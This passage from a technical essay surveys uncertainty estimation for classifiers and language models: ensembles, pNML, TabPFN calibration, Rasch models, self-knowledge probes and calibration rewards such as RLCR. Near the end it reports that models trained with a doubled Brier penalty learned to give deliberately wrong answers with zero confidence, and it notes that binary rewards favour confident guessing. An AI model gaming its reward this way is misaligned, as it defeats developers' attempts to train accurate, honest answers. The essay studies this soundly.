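Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, apply the idea to already trained classifiers. They store the features of every image in the classifier's training set, ImageNet. For a new image, they accept the classifier's prediction only if enough training images lie within a certain distance. The features come from a separate network with its own training data, so whether an image counts as close to the classifier's training data also depends on that second network. On a scale from 0 (no gain in accuracy from rejecting distant images) to 1 (the best possible gain), one classifier scored 0.45 with features from a large recent network and 0.19 with features from a small one.

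All these methods depend on where the training inputs lie, and they can flag an input only for being unusual. If a hospital recorded the wrong diagnosis for a thousand typical patients, a model trained on those records would make a confident error about the next typical patient.

### Deep ensembles and the bootstrap

A *deep ensemble*, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, consists of several copies of a network trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The copies' predictions are averaged, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. The bootstrap, which Riley and Collins used for clinical models, instead trains each model on a different resample of the training cases.

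The two methods sample different sources of variation. A deep ensemble shows what other seeds would have produced from this training set, while the bootstrap estimates what other training sets of this size would have produced. (With neural networks, the bootstrap usually varies the seed as well.)

To illustrate the difference, suppose a learner predicts coin flips by reporting the observed frequency of heads. The table gives the standard deviation of the members' predictions next to the spread of a Bayesian learner's posterior.

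| Method | What varies | 3 heads in 10 tosses | 2 heads in 2 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Random seed | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrap | Resampled tosses | 0.14 | 0 |
| Bayesian learner, uniform prior | Possible biases of the coin | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The ensemble's members always give the same prediction, because counting heads gives the same answer with any seed. The bootstrap comes close to the Bayesian answer after ten tosses, but it fails when the only data are two heads, because every resample also contains only heads.

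Neither method can detect an error that all the members share. Suppose the true probability of a stroke is 50% and two members predict 60% and 80%. Their average squared distance from the truth is 0.05, while the squared distance of their averaged prediction, 70%, is 0.04. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two predictions, and it is the only part of the error that shows up as disagreement. If both members had predicted 70%, the error of 0.04 would remain, but the ensemble would appear certain because its members agree. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this identity for the log loss. The identity guarantees that the averaged prediction's loss is never higher than the members' average loss, which helps explain why ensembles remain popular.

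### Two ways for disagreement to mislead

Young proved two results about ensembles in the paper that introduced the box with two buttons. In the first, the members agree even though real uncertainty remains.

Suppose each member of an ensemble trains on many simulated boxes and learns to predict, from presses of button 0 alone, which colour button 1 will give. The best prediction is always 50% green, so with enough training every member makes that prediction and they no longer disagree. An ensemble that represented the uncertainty about a box's colour would contain two groups, one predicting green with near certainty and the other red.

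Young tested this on the noisy version of the box, where the epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits regardless of the amount of training. The disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training.

This result holds only if there is a single best predictor that the network can represent and training reaches it from any seed. Both conditions are most plausible for networks trained on a practically unlimited supply of simulated tasks.

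The second result concerns the opposite situation, in which many different models fit the training data perfectly. Take a linear model with two weights, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and a single training example with $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = 3$. Training moves $w_1$ to 3 but leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value, because $x_2$ is zero in the example. At the new input $(1, 1)$, each ensemble member predicts $3 + w_2$, so the standard deviation of the predictions equals $\alpha$, the standard deviation the developer chose for the starting weights, which could be 0.1 or 10 with the same data.

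In general, for a linear model with more weights than examples and no noise, Young shows that

$$\text{ensemble variance} = \alpha^2\, \|P x\|^2, \qquad \text{Bayesian variance} = \tau^2\, \|P x\|^2.$$

$Px$ is the part of the input $x$ that points in directions absent from the training data, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the weights under the prior. The two variances match only if $\alpha$ equals $\tau$. In an experiment with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula predicted the ensembles' variance with a typical error of 1.9%.

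Both formulas contain the same $\|Px\|^2$, so in this setting the ensemble correctly ranks inputs by uncertainty even when the size of that uncertainty is arbitrary. The ranking is enough to choose which cases to send to an expert, but not to state a 95% interval. Developers can also choose the starting weights to match a prior, an idea that Ian Osband and colleagues turned into a method in 2018.

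An ordinary deep ensemble, trained once on one dataset, is closer to the second situation, although Young proved this result only for linear models. In practice, developers stop training early and tune the starting weights, so most ensembles fall between the two extremes.

### Retraining with every possible answer

Another approach tests how easily the training data could accommodate each possible answer. *Predictive normalised maximum likelihood*, or pNML, works as follows, in the description given by *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024):

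1. Add the new case $x$ to the training set with one of the possible labels.
2. Find the model that best fits this enlarged training set.
3. Record the probability that this model gives to the added label.
4. Repeat for every other label, then divide the recorded probabilities by their sum.

The retraining resembles that in full conformal prediction, but the result is a probability for each label. The formula is

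$$q(y \mid x, D) = \frac{p_{\hat\theta(D, x, y)}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} p_{\hat\theta(D, x, y')}(y' \mid x)},$$

where $\hat\theta(D, x, y)$ is the model fitted with the label $y$ added. The logarithm of the sum in the denominator, called the *regret*, serves as the measure of uncertainty. If the data firmly rule out all labels but one, the sum is close to 1 and the regret is close to zero. If the model can happily accept any label, the sum is close to the number of labels.

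The best-fitting model for the coin again sets the probability of heads to the observed frequency of heads. After two heads, adding another head gives three heads in three, so the fitted probability of heads is 1. Adding a tail instead gives one tail in three, so the fitted probability of tails is 1/3. Dividing 1 by the sum of these two probabilities, 4/3, gives heads a probability of 3/4.

| Tosses seen | Score for heads | Score for tails | Probability of heads | Regret |
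|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 2 heads in 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.42 bits |
| 5 heads in 10 | 6/11 | 6/11 | 1/2 | 0.13 bits |
| 500 heads in 1,000 | 501/1001 | 501/1001 | 1/2 | 0.0014 bits |

A Bayesian with a uniform prior would give the same probabilities, although pNML has no prior. The regret also differs between the learner with no data and the learner with 1,000 tosses, even though both give heads a probability of 1/2.

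The method still depends on the model family. The regret compares the prediction with that of an imaginary learner who knows the answer in advance but must use the same family, so it leaves out any error this learner would also make. When a straight line is fitted to 250 points from a sine curve, one more point barely moves the line, so the regret is small even where the line is clearly wrong. A very flexible network has the opposite problem. If it can memorise any label for the new image, each of ten classes gets a probability of 10%, whatever the image shows.

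Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *Deep pNML*, dealt with this by restricting the retraining. They first trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. Then, for each test image and each of the ten labels, they added the image with that label to the training set and trained only the last layers for ten more passes. Accuracy stayed at 91.8%, but the average log loss fell from 0.194 to 0.167 and its standard deviation from 0.82 to 0.31, because the method made fewer very confident mistakes. On the roughly 70% of images with the lowest regret, 99% of its predictions were correct.

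The regret also rose with bad labels, which don't affect the uncertainty estimate of a Gaussian process with fixed settings. With correct training labels, the average regret was 0.49 on a scale with a maximum of 1. When Bibas and colleagues gave a fifth of the training images random labels, it rose to 0.81.

The obvious drawback is the cost. The 10,000 test images needed 100,000 separate rounds of extra training. Later methods approximate the retraining:

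- *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) retrains only the last layer in theory, and derives a formula for the result, so no actual retraining is necessary.
- Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, replace the training set with an approximate posterior over the network's weights. Each candidate label then requires an adjustment to the weights, but not another pass through the training data.

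Both methods lose some of pNML's appeal. The first does not account for how the new case might have changed the earlier layers, and the second is limited by the quality of its approximate posterior.

### Networks that read the training set

A *prior-fitted network* takes the whole training set $D$ and the new case $x$ as input and returns a prediction in a single pass. Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021. The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables such as patient records.

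The network learns to do this in advance, from simulated data:

1. Draw a random process that generates data, such as a coin with a random bias.
2. Use it to generate a small dataset, and hide one of the labels.
3. Train the network to predict the hidden label from the rest of the dataset.
4. Repeat with a new random process, millions of times.

If the simulated coins have biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, a network trained to minimise log loss learns to give 3/4 as the probability of another head after two heads. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would give the same answer, but the network gets there without anyone calculating a posterior. TabPFN is trained mainly on data simulated from random systems of causes and effects, and *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of simulated datasets at about 130 million.

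So there are two sets of training data. The user supplies $D$, and the network's output changes with it, as a prediction should. The simulated datasets act as the prior, and the user can't easily change them. In the notation used earlier, they are part of the learning algorithm $A$.

A network that takes $D$ as input also doesn't necessarily show how much its prediction depends on $D$. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 whether $D$ contains no tosses or 500 heads in 1,000. A user could tell these cases apart by adding an imaginary head to $D$ and running the network again, as in the paired method of Johnson and colleagues. In 2025, Thomas Nagler and David Rügamer developed a similar method that builds a posterior from the effects of many imagined outcomes.

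Hülskamp and colleagues split the error of a prior-fitted network into three parts. Even a perfect Bayesian would make some errors because $D$ is finite. The network also only approximates the Bayesian answer. Finally, real datasets may differ from the simulated ones.

They measured the second part by training a network on a prior simple enough to allow a slow but accurate Bayesian calculation for comparison. The two agreed closely, differing mainly at dataset sizes that were rare in training. No such reference exists for more realistic priors, so they compared separately trained networks. Young's first result implies that these should eventually agree completely. But even with much more simulated data, the share of cases where two networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one design and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another.

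Some disagreement remains, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty in Young's box. It was concentrated in a small share of cases, plausibly ones that are rare in the simulated data. Averaging eight full-size networks improved on the average member in all 51 real datasets tested.

Agreement between different products is also weak evidence that a prediction is correct. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that six tabular foundation models were right and wrong about nearly the same cases, with a score of 0.961 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap.

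### How well calibrated prior-fitted networks are

*Coarse composition suffices* (2026) uses TabPFN to predict the effects of small proteins on microbes and describes the model's probabilities as "calibrated by construction". They would be calibrated on average over the simulated datasets if the network matched the Bayesian answer exactly. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that this calibration carries over to real data only where the prior adequately captures how those data arise.

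Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, used simulated patients with known true risks to compare three current networks with FLIC, a version of logistic regression designed for data with few events. Ebrahim counted a model as calibrated if its average predicted risk was close to the true average and its predictions were neither too extreme nor too moderate. The table shows how often each model was calibrated when trained on 3,000 patients.

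| Model | 3% of patients have the event | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | 35–50% | 63–78% | 75–83% |
| TabICLv2 | 1–3% | 8–13% | 29–39% |
| TabICLv2, one setting changed | not tested | 62–71% | not tested |

The setting in the last row is the *temperature*, which divides the network's scores before they become probabilities. TabICLv2's developers set it to 0.9, which makes every prediction slightly more extreme. Changing it to 1 removed most of the difference between TabICLv2's predictions and the other models'. With the same network, data and patient, a doctor using the default setting would therefore get a different confidence than one using a temperature of 1.

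In the main tests, the networks were clearly better than FLIC only with very little data, such as 200 patients of whom about six had the event. Across 1,000 randomly generated problems, however, each network was clearly closer to the true risks than FLIC in 25% to 38% of them and clearly further away in none. I think the networks have a real but limited advantage, mostly on small datasets with many features.

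*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive result on 241 real datasets, partly because it compared the networks with different methods. Nearly all of the 11 networks tested were better calibrated than boosted trees and an ordinary neural network. For numerical outcomes, the networks' 90% intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes without correction. Coverage in the worst-covered subgroup was always lower than overall, though only slightly for the best networks. Conformal methods didn't reliably close this gap. Averaging more passes through the same network improved accuracy for every classifier, but it improved calibration within classes for only 5 of 11.

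The prior can also let unlabelled patients affect predictions in ways that users don't expect. In a standard Bayesian analysis, a new patient's features give no information about how features relate to outcomes in general. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that this doesn't hold for common priors, because their simulated processes link patients' features to that relationship. An unlabelled patient then counts as evidence about which process generated the data. This can help the network learn from unlabelled records, and the effect fades as labelled data accumulate. But if no simulated process matches reality, the network may favour processes that explain the patients' features well and their outcomes badly.

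No prior helps when $D$ comes from the wrong population. Ebrahim also trained the models on real stroke patients, 80% of whom died or became dependent on others, and tested them on patients for whom the rate was 55%. Every model overestimated the risk. The average error for FLIC and the three networks was 20 to 22 percentage points. Adjusting their predictions with data from 500 local patients reduced it to about two points.

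## Whether a language model's confidence reflects the question or the model

Some questions are hard for almost every language model. If models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, confidence estimates learned from one model's record of right and wrong answers should work nearly as well for another. Confidence would then depend mostly on the question rather than the model. Researchers can check how far this holds by measuring how much models differ in which questions they get right.

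Different models often get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on the same questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Two models that each got 60% right independently of one another would match on only 52%.

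### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for exams. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), it puts a person's ability and a question's difficulty on a common scale. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) gives the simplest version, also known as the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

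$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the person or model answering, and $b$ is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. The table applies the formula to a strong model with an ability of 2.2 and a weak one with an ability of $-0.85$.

| Question | Difficulty | Strong model is right | Weak model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
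| Easy | $-3$ | 99% | 90% |
| Medium | 0 | 90% | 30% |
| Hard | 2 | 55% | 5% |

The questions' order of difficulty is the same for both models, but the right confidence on the medium question is 90% for one and 30% for the other. So confidence depends on the model's ability as well as the question, even if difficulty is a property of the question alone.

The objection is still partly right. If the Rasch model were exact, the questions would have the same order of difficulty for every language model, and one number per model, its ability, would be enough to turn difficulties into confidences. Anyone with a list of difficulties could give a new model a short test, estimate its ability, and calculate its chance of success on every other question.

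*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) found that a Rasch model, which gives each language model a single ability value, fitted results across many datasets well. Versions with more parameters per question did no better, but probably because there were too few language models to estimate the extra parameters.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. Two of the models, both versions of Llama-3-70B, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but one was better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at logic puzzles about three objects. The Rasch model can't describe this difference because it gives each language model a single ability, so it would give both Llama models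 almost the same chance of answering any given question correctly.

Some of these differences have little to do with knowledge. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of Mistral 7B on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. The two versions answered 109 and 113 questions correctly, but one was about 30 percentage points more accurate when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points more accurate when it was C.

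In a made-up example of how such a habit affects confidence, two models answer 100 questions whose correct answer is "yes" and 100 whose correct answer is "no".

| | Model that leans towards "yes" | Model that leans towards "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the answer is "yes" | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Right when the answer is "no" | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Right overall | 65% | 65% |
| Share of its "yes" answers that are right | 90 of 150 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

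The two models have the same overall score, but if both answer "yes" to the same question and nothing else distinguishes that question, the right confidence is 60% for one model and 80% for the other.

The difficulty of a question also depends on which models are tested. Luo and colleagues define an easy question as one that is easy for the models they evaluated, and the same questions could rank differently in difficulty for another group of models. Venn's reference class problem therefore applies to models as well as to patients.

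### Can one model predict another's success?

If a model has private information about which questions it can answer, it should predict its own success better than another model can. Hanqi Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict from a question alone whether a particular model would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

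Qwen's predictions of Llama's success were right 78.2% of the time, and Llama's predictions of its own success were right 77.6% of the time. These percentages aren't very informative by themselves, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, and a predictor that always expected success would be right just as often. A better measure is AUROC, the chance that a random question Llama got right receives a higher confidence than a random question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

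| Predictor | Whose success | AUROC from the question alone | AUROC from the question and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Given only the question, Qwen predicted whether Llama would answer correctly about as well as Llama did. Qwen was somewhat better than Llama at predicting Qwen's success, but this may only mean that Qwen is the better predictor in general. When the models also saw the answer, Qwen was much better at judging whether it was correct, even for Llama's answers. Qwen gets more MMLU questions right than Llama (83.5%), so it can often recognise a wrong answer that Llama can't.

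Xiao and colleagues then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. Given a question and a model's answer, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted whether the answer was right 82.9% of the time on average. Eight separate predictors, each trained on a single model's record, averaged 80.7%. The shared predictor was more accurate for all eight models.

This makes a good case that much of what predicts success is common to all models. But the shared predictor doesn't work from the question alone. Its prompt includes the name of the model that gave the answer, and its training data include that model's record. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, while AUROC hardly moved (from 0.852 to 0.847). The Rasch model suggests a reason. A name is a clue to ability, which moves all of a model's confidences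 up or down without changing the order of the questions. (This can't be the whole explanation, because the average calibration error stayed the same.)

The shared predictor also worked on models whose records were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini, it was right 80.0% of the time, versus 78.7% for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. For Qwen3-32B, the two kinds of predictor were about equally accurate. This result is the study's strongest support for the objection. However, the predictor was given these models' full written answers, so it could check their content and use cues in their phrasing.

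The shared predictor did less well on unfamiliar questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. After training on MMLU, the shared predictor had a calibration error of 0.105 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, compared with 0.023 for a predictor trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting the shared predictor's confidences with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its error to 0.031. So the confidence it gives depends on its own training data as well as on the model it is evaluating.

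### Testing only where models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that tests like this can hide a model's private information. Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. An outside predictor that perfectly predicts B's results will also be correct about A on those 80 questions, without using any information specific to A. A's private information can only make a difference on the remaining 20.

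They therefore used the following method:

1. Record a model's internal activity after it has read a question but before it answers.
2. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from this activity whether the model will be right.
3. Train other probes to predict the same model's success from the internal activity of *other* models reading the question.
4. Compare the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

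The probes train on all the questions, including those where the models agree. If they trained only on disagreements, an outside probe could score well just by learning that the target model succeeds whenever its own model fails.

On the full set of questions, a model's own activity gave no consistent advantage, as Xiao and colleagues also found. On the disagreements, it did better for factual questions in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. It gave no advantage for mathematics, and outside probes were usually better on one of the two mathematical datasets.

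Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, meaning that using a model's own activity closes about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. If the best outside probe scores 0.50, for example, closing 5% of the gap gives 0.525. When a larger model was added as another outside source, the three original models had AUROC gains of 0.015 to 0.034. Judging from these figures, even the models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, which is close to guessing. Using each network's best layer instead of an average over layers raised the gains to between 0.03 and 0.08.

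Another reason for caution is that the gap may overstate how much the target model's activity adds. An outside probe that picks up private information about its own model loses points on this test, because whenever its own model succeeds here, the other fails. But this can only happen if some private information exists, so the result still counts against the view that the question determines everything.

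The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and began to grow about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think this is because each model retrieves different facts from memory, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on its structure. When they reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on factual questions, so a large part of the signal seems to be familiarity with the topic.

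Together, the two studies suggest that most of what makes a language model's success predictable is shared with other models, and that an outside predictor can learn it. They also suggest that a small part is specific to the model, at least for facts. Neither study shows that one confidence value per question would be right for all models, and both trained their predictors on the successes and failures of the particular model being predicted.

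A more direct test compares a model with an earlier version of itself. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, took the confidences from an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and reused them for later checkpoints. Over all TriviaQA questions, the reused confidences separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. On questions that one later checkpoint got right and another got wrong, their AUROC was exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance. A confidence that depends only on the question can't do better there, because it is the same for the right answer and the wrong one.

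### Who decides what the model doesn't know?

This affects how developers should teach a model to say "I don't know". Suppose a person writes the training answers. The person knows some things that the model doesn't, and the reverse. ("Knows" here just means that the model usually answers correctly.)

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **The writer knows, and gives the answer** | The model learns to say what it knows | The model learns to assert things it doesn't know |
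| **The writer doesn't know, and says so** | The model learns to hold back what it knows | The model learns to admit ignorance |

Only training examples in the upper left and lower right cells teach the right behaviour, and which cell a question falls into depends on the model. For the medium question in the Rasch example, "I don't know" would be a reasonable training answer for the model with a 30% chance of being right, but a bad one for the model with a 90% chance. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk. The label therefore has to come from testing the model that will be trained.

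In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before giving one. They built the labels from the model's own answers, sampling 30 for each question and checking them. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know", which teaches the model a probability of two-thirds. A stronger model would get different labels for the same questions.

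*Refusal-aware tuning* applies the same idea to the model's written output. In 2023, Hanning Zhang and colleagues compared a model's answers with the correct ones in its fine-tuning data. They added a statement of certainty to the examples it got right and a statement of uncertainty to those it got wrong, then trained the model on the modified data.

Meta used a similar method for Llama 3 in 2024, under the name *knowledge probing*:

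1. Take a passage from the data the model was pretrained on.
2. Have the model write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from the model without showing it the passage.
4. Check the answers against the passage, with the model itself as judge.
5. Where the answers are consistently informative but wrong, train the model to decline the question.

Step 3 matters most for this argument because it tests whether the model has learned what the passage says, instead of inferring this from the passage's presence in the pretraining data.

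Also in 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested the upper right cell of the table directly. They sorted factual questions by how reliably a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known. Stopping the training early avoided most of these added mistakes, because the model hadn't yet learned many of the unknown facts. As with the other methods, which facts count as unknown depends on the model.

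### What a model learns from its own record

Correct labels don't settle what a model will learn from them. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, followed Kadavath's approach with ten open-weight models, training each to predict its own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. At the start, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. (The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the trained models gave their confidence through a probe instead of in words.)

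Yax and colleagues then distinguished between accuracy and consistency, either of which the trained confidence could be tracking. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an accuracy of zero and a consistency of one.

On questions similar to the training data, confidence followed accuracy. On arithmetic questions, for instance, one model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On questions less like the training data, confidence mostly followed consistency. On medical questions from new specialties, the same model's confidence correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. The model was far too confident on many questions where it consistently chose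 the wrong option.

These results fit with the studies of self-prediction. An outsider could also learn a model's record on familiar topics, and Yax and colleagues compare it to observing the model from outside. Consistency is a property of the model's own answers, so it varies between models and is available for any question, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. The experiments covered only fairly small models answering without written reasoning, so larger models that reason first may behave differently.

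### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Since about 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train many models to reason. The model tries to answer a question and usually receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong guess therefore gets the same reward as "I don't know", and a lucky guess gets 1. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score answers the same way, so developers who aim for high scores also end up rewarding confident guesses.

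Other kinds of training after pretraining can hurt calibration too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than their base models, whatever the chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that the same models are also more confident in the same answer to the same question when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user.

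Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that calibration pays. Their method, RLCR, asks the model for an answer and a confidence $q$, and subtracts a Brier penalty:

$$\text{reward} = a - (q - a)^2, \quad \text{with } a = 1 \text{ if the answer is right and } 0 \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

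No one has to label which questions the model can answer, because the reward depends on the model's own answers. In the Rasch example, the strong model's expected reward on the medium question is highest, at 0.81, when it states 90% confidence, while the weak model's is highest, at 0.09, when it states 30%. If the weak model also stated 90%, its expected reward would be $-0.27$.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model couldn't always find the answer. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

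| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, and reduced it from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematical problems. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR was much better calibrated than the alternatives, but its stated confidence still typically differed from its accuracy by 21 percentage points, which is too much to take that confidence at face value. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration on these datasets worse than in the base model.

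The details of the reward matter because some rewards can encourage wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested a reward in which the Brier penalty counts double. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the best expected reward is $p(2p - 1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. A model can avoid this loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which makes its confidence perfectly calibrated but its answer useless.

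Some models learned to do this. On the hardest questions in a modified version of HotpotQA, a small Qwen model's accuracy was 21.0% when only correctness was rewarded and 9.6% with the doubled penalty. On the easiest questions, it was 62.7% and 53.0%. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of math problems but hardly changed on another. Rewarding calibration alone brought accuracy close to zero on every dataset. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

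Tan and colleagues also connect RLCR with a proposal by Adam Kalai and colleagues for scoring tests. The examiner announces a threshold $t$ in advance. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t = 75\%$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only for someone more than 75% sure. Averaging the scores from many such tests with different values of $t$ gives a reward for stated confidence. The RLCR reward is such an average, with weight $2(1-t)$ on each threshold $t$.

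Other weights also reward honest confidence and correct answers, but they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with them generally leaned towards whichever was penalised less. So a model's stated confidence can depend on which formula its developers chose, even when the same response would be ideal under every formula.

Another problem is that a model can be calibrated on average without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence is calibrated, like the forecaster Carol, who gave every day a 50% chance of rain. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained with RLCR and similar methods tend to use only a few confidence values, and use the same ones for right and wrong answers. The paper attributes this partly to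 the model writing its confidence as text, which training can adjust only indirectly, and proposes reading the confidence from a trainable output instead.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same pattern and tests a different remedy, a round of supervised training on confidence statements before reinforcement learning. This training roughly doubled the number of different confidence values the model tried per question. It also improved the Brier score and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, without lowering accuracy.

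### What later training does to confidence

Developers often fine-tune a model again after its confidence training, and their customers may fine-tune it further. This changes what the model knows, how it expresses itself, or both.

In one setting in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning worsened the Brier score of a model's stated confidence by 14.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A gentler method, designed to preserve earlier abilities, still worsened it by 9.1 points. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the quality of confidence scores could change considerably from one pass through the fine-tuning data to the next, and that the best type of score changed as well, so a score chosen before another pass may no longer be the best choice after it.

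A model can retain information about which questions it can't answer even after it stops expressing uncertainty. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) studied models that had begun, after fine-tuning, to invent answers when they should have said they didn't know. Probes of the models' internal activity could still identify the questions they couldn't answer, and probes trained on the original model worked on the fine-tuned one without retraining. In such cases, it may be enough to restore the model's way of expressing uncertainty.

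That won't work if the model's knowledge has changed and the confidence estimate hasn't changed with it. Wang and colleagues trained models to state their confidence using checkpoints from early in pretraining, then tested them on later checkpoints. The table gives their results for Olmo 3 32B on TriviaQA. The last column shows how often the right answer received the higher confidence in pairs of checkpoints where only one got the question right, counting gains and losses of knowledge equally.

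| Source of confidence | AUROC, all questions | Right answer gets higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint's confidences, reused | 0.85 | 50% (chance) |
| Training on early checkpoints | 0.86 | 64% |
| How often the current checkpoint gives the same answer | 0.90 | 68% |
| Training on the later checkpoints' own answers | 0.90 | 69% |

Training on early checkpoints partly transferred to later ones, but fresh labels from the later checkpoints worked better. The error predictors that saw only the input had the same problem, since their records went out of date after retraining. Consistency, which needs no training, did almost as well as the fresh labels here but was further behind in some other tests.

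The shared predictor from *Generalized Correctness Models* did as well as fresh labels on the smallest of the three models that Wang and colleagues tested. It did worse than fresh labels on the two larger models because it more often couldn't answer the questions itself. A fixed external predictor can therefore become less useful as the models it assesses improve.

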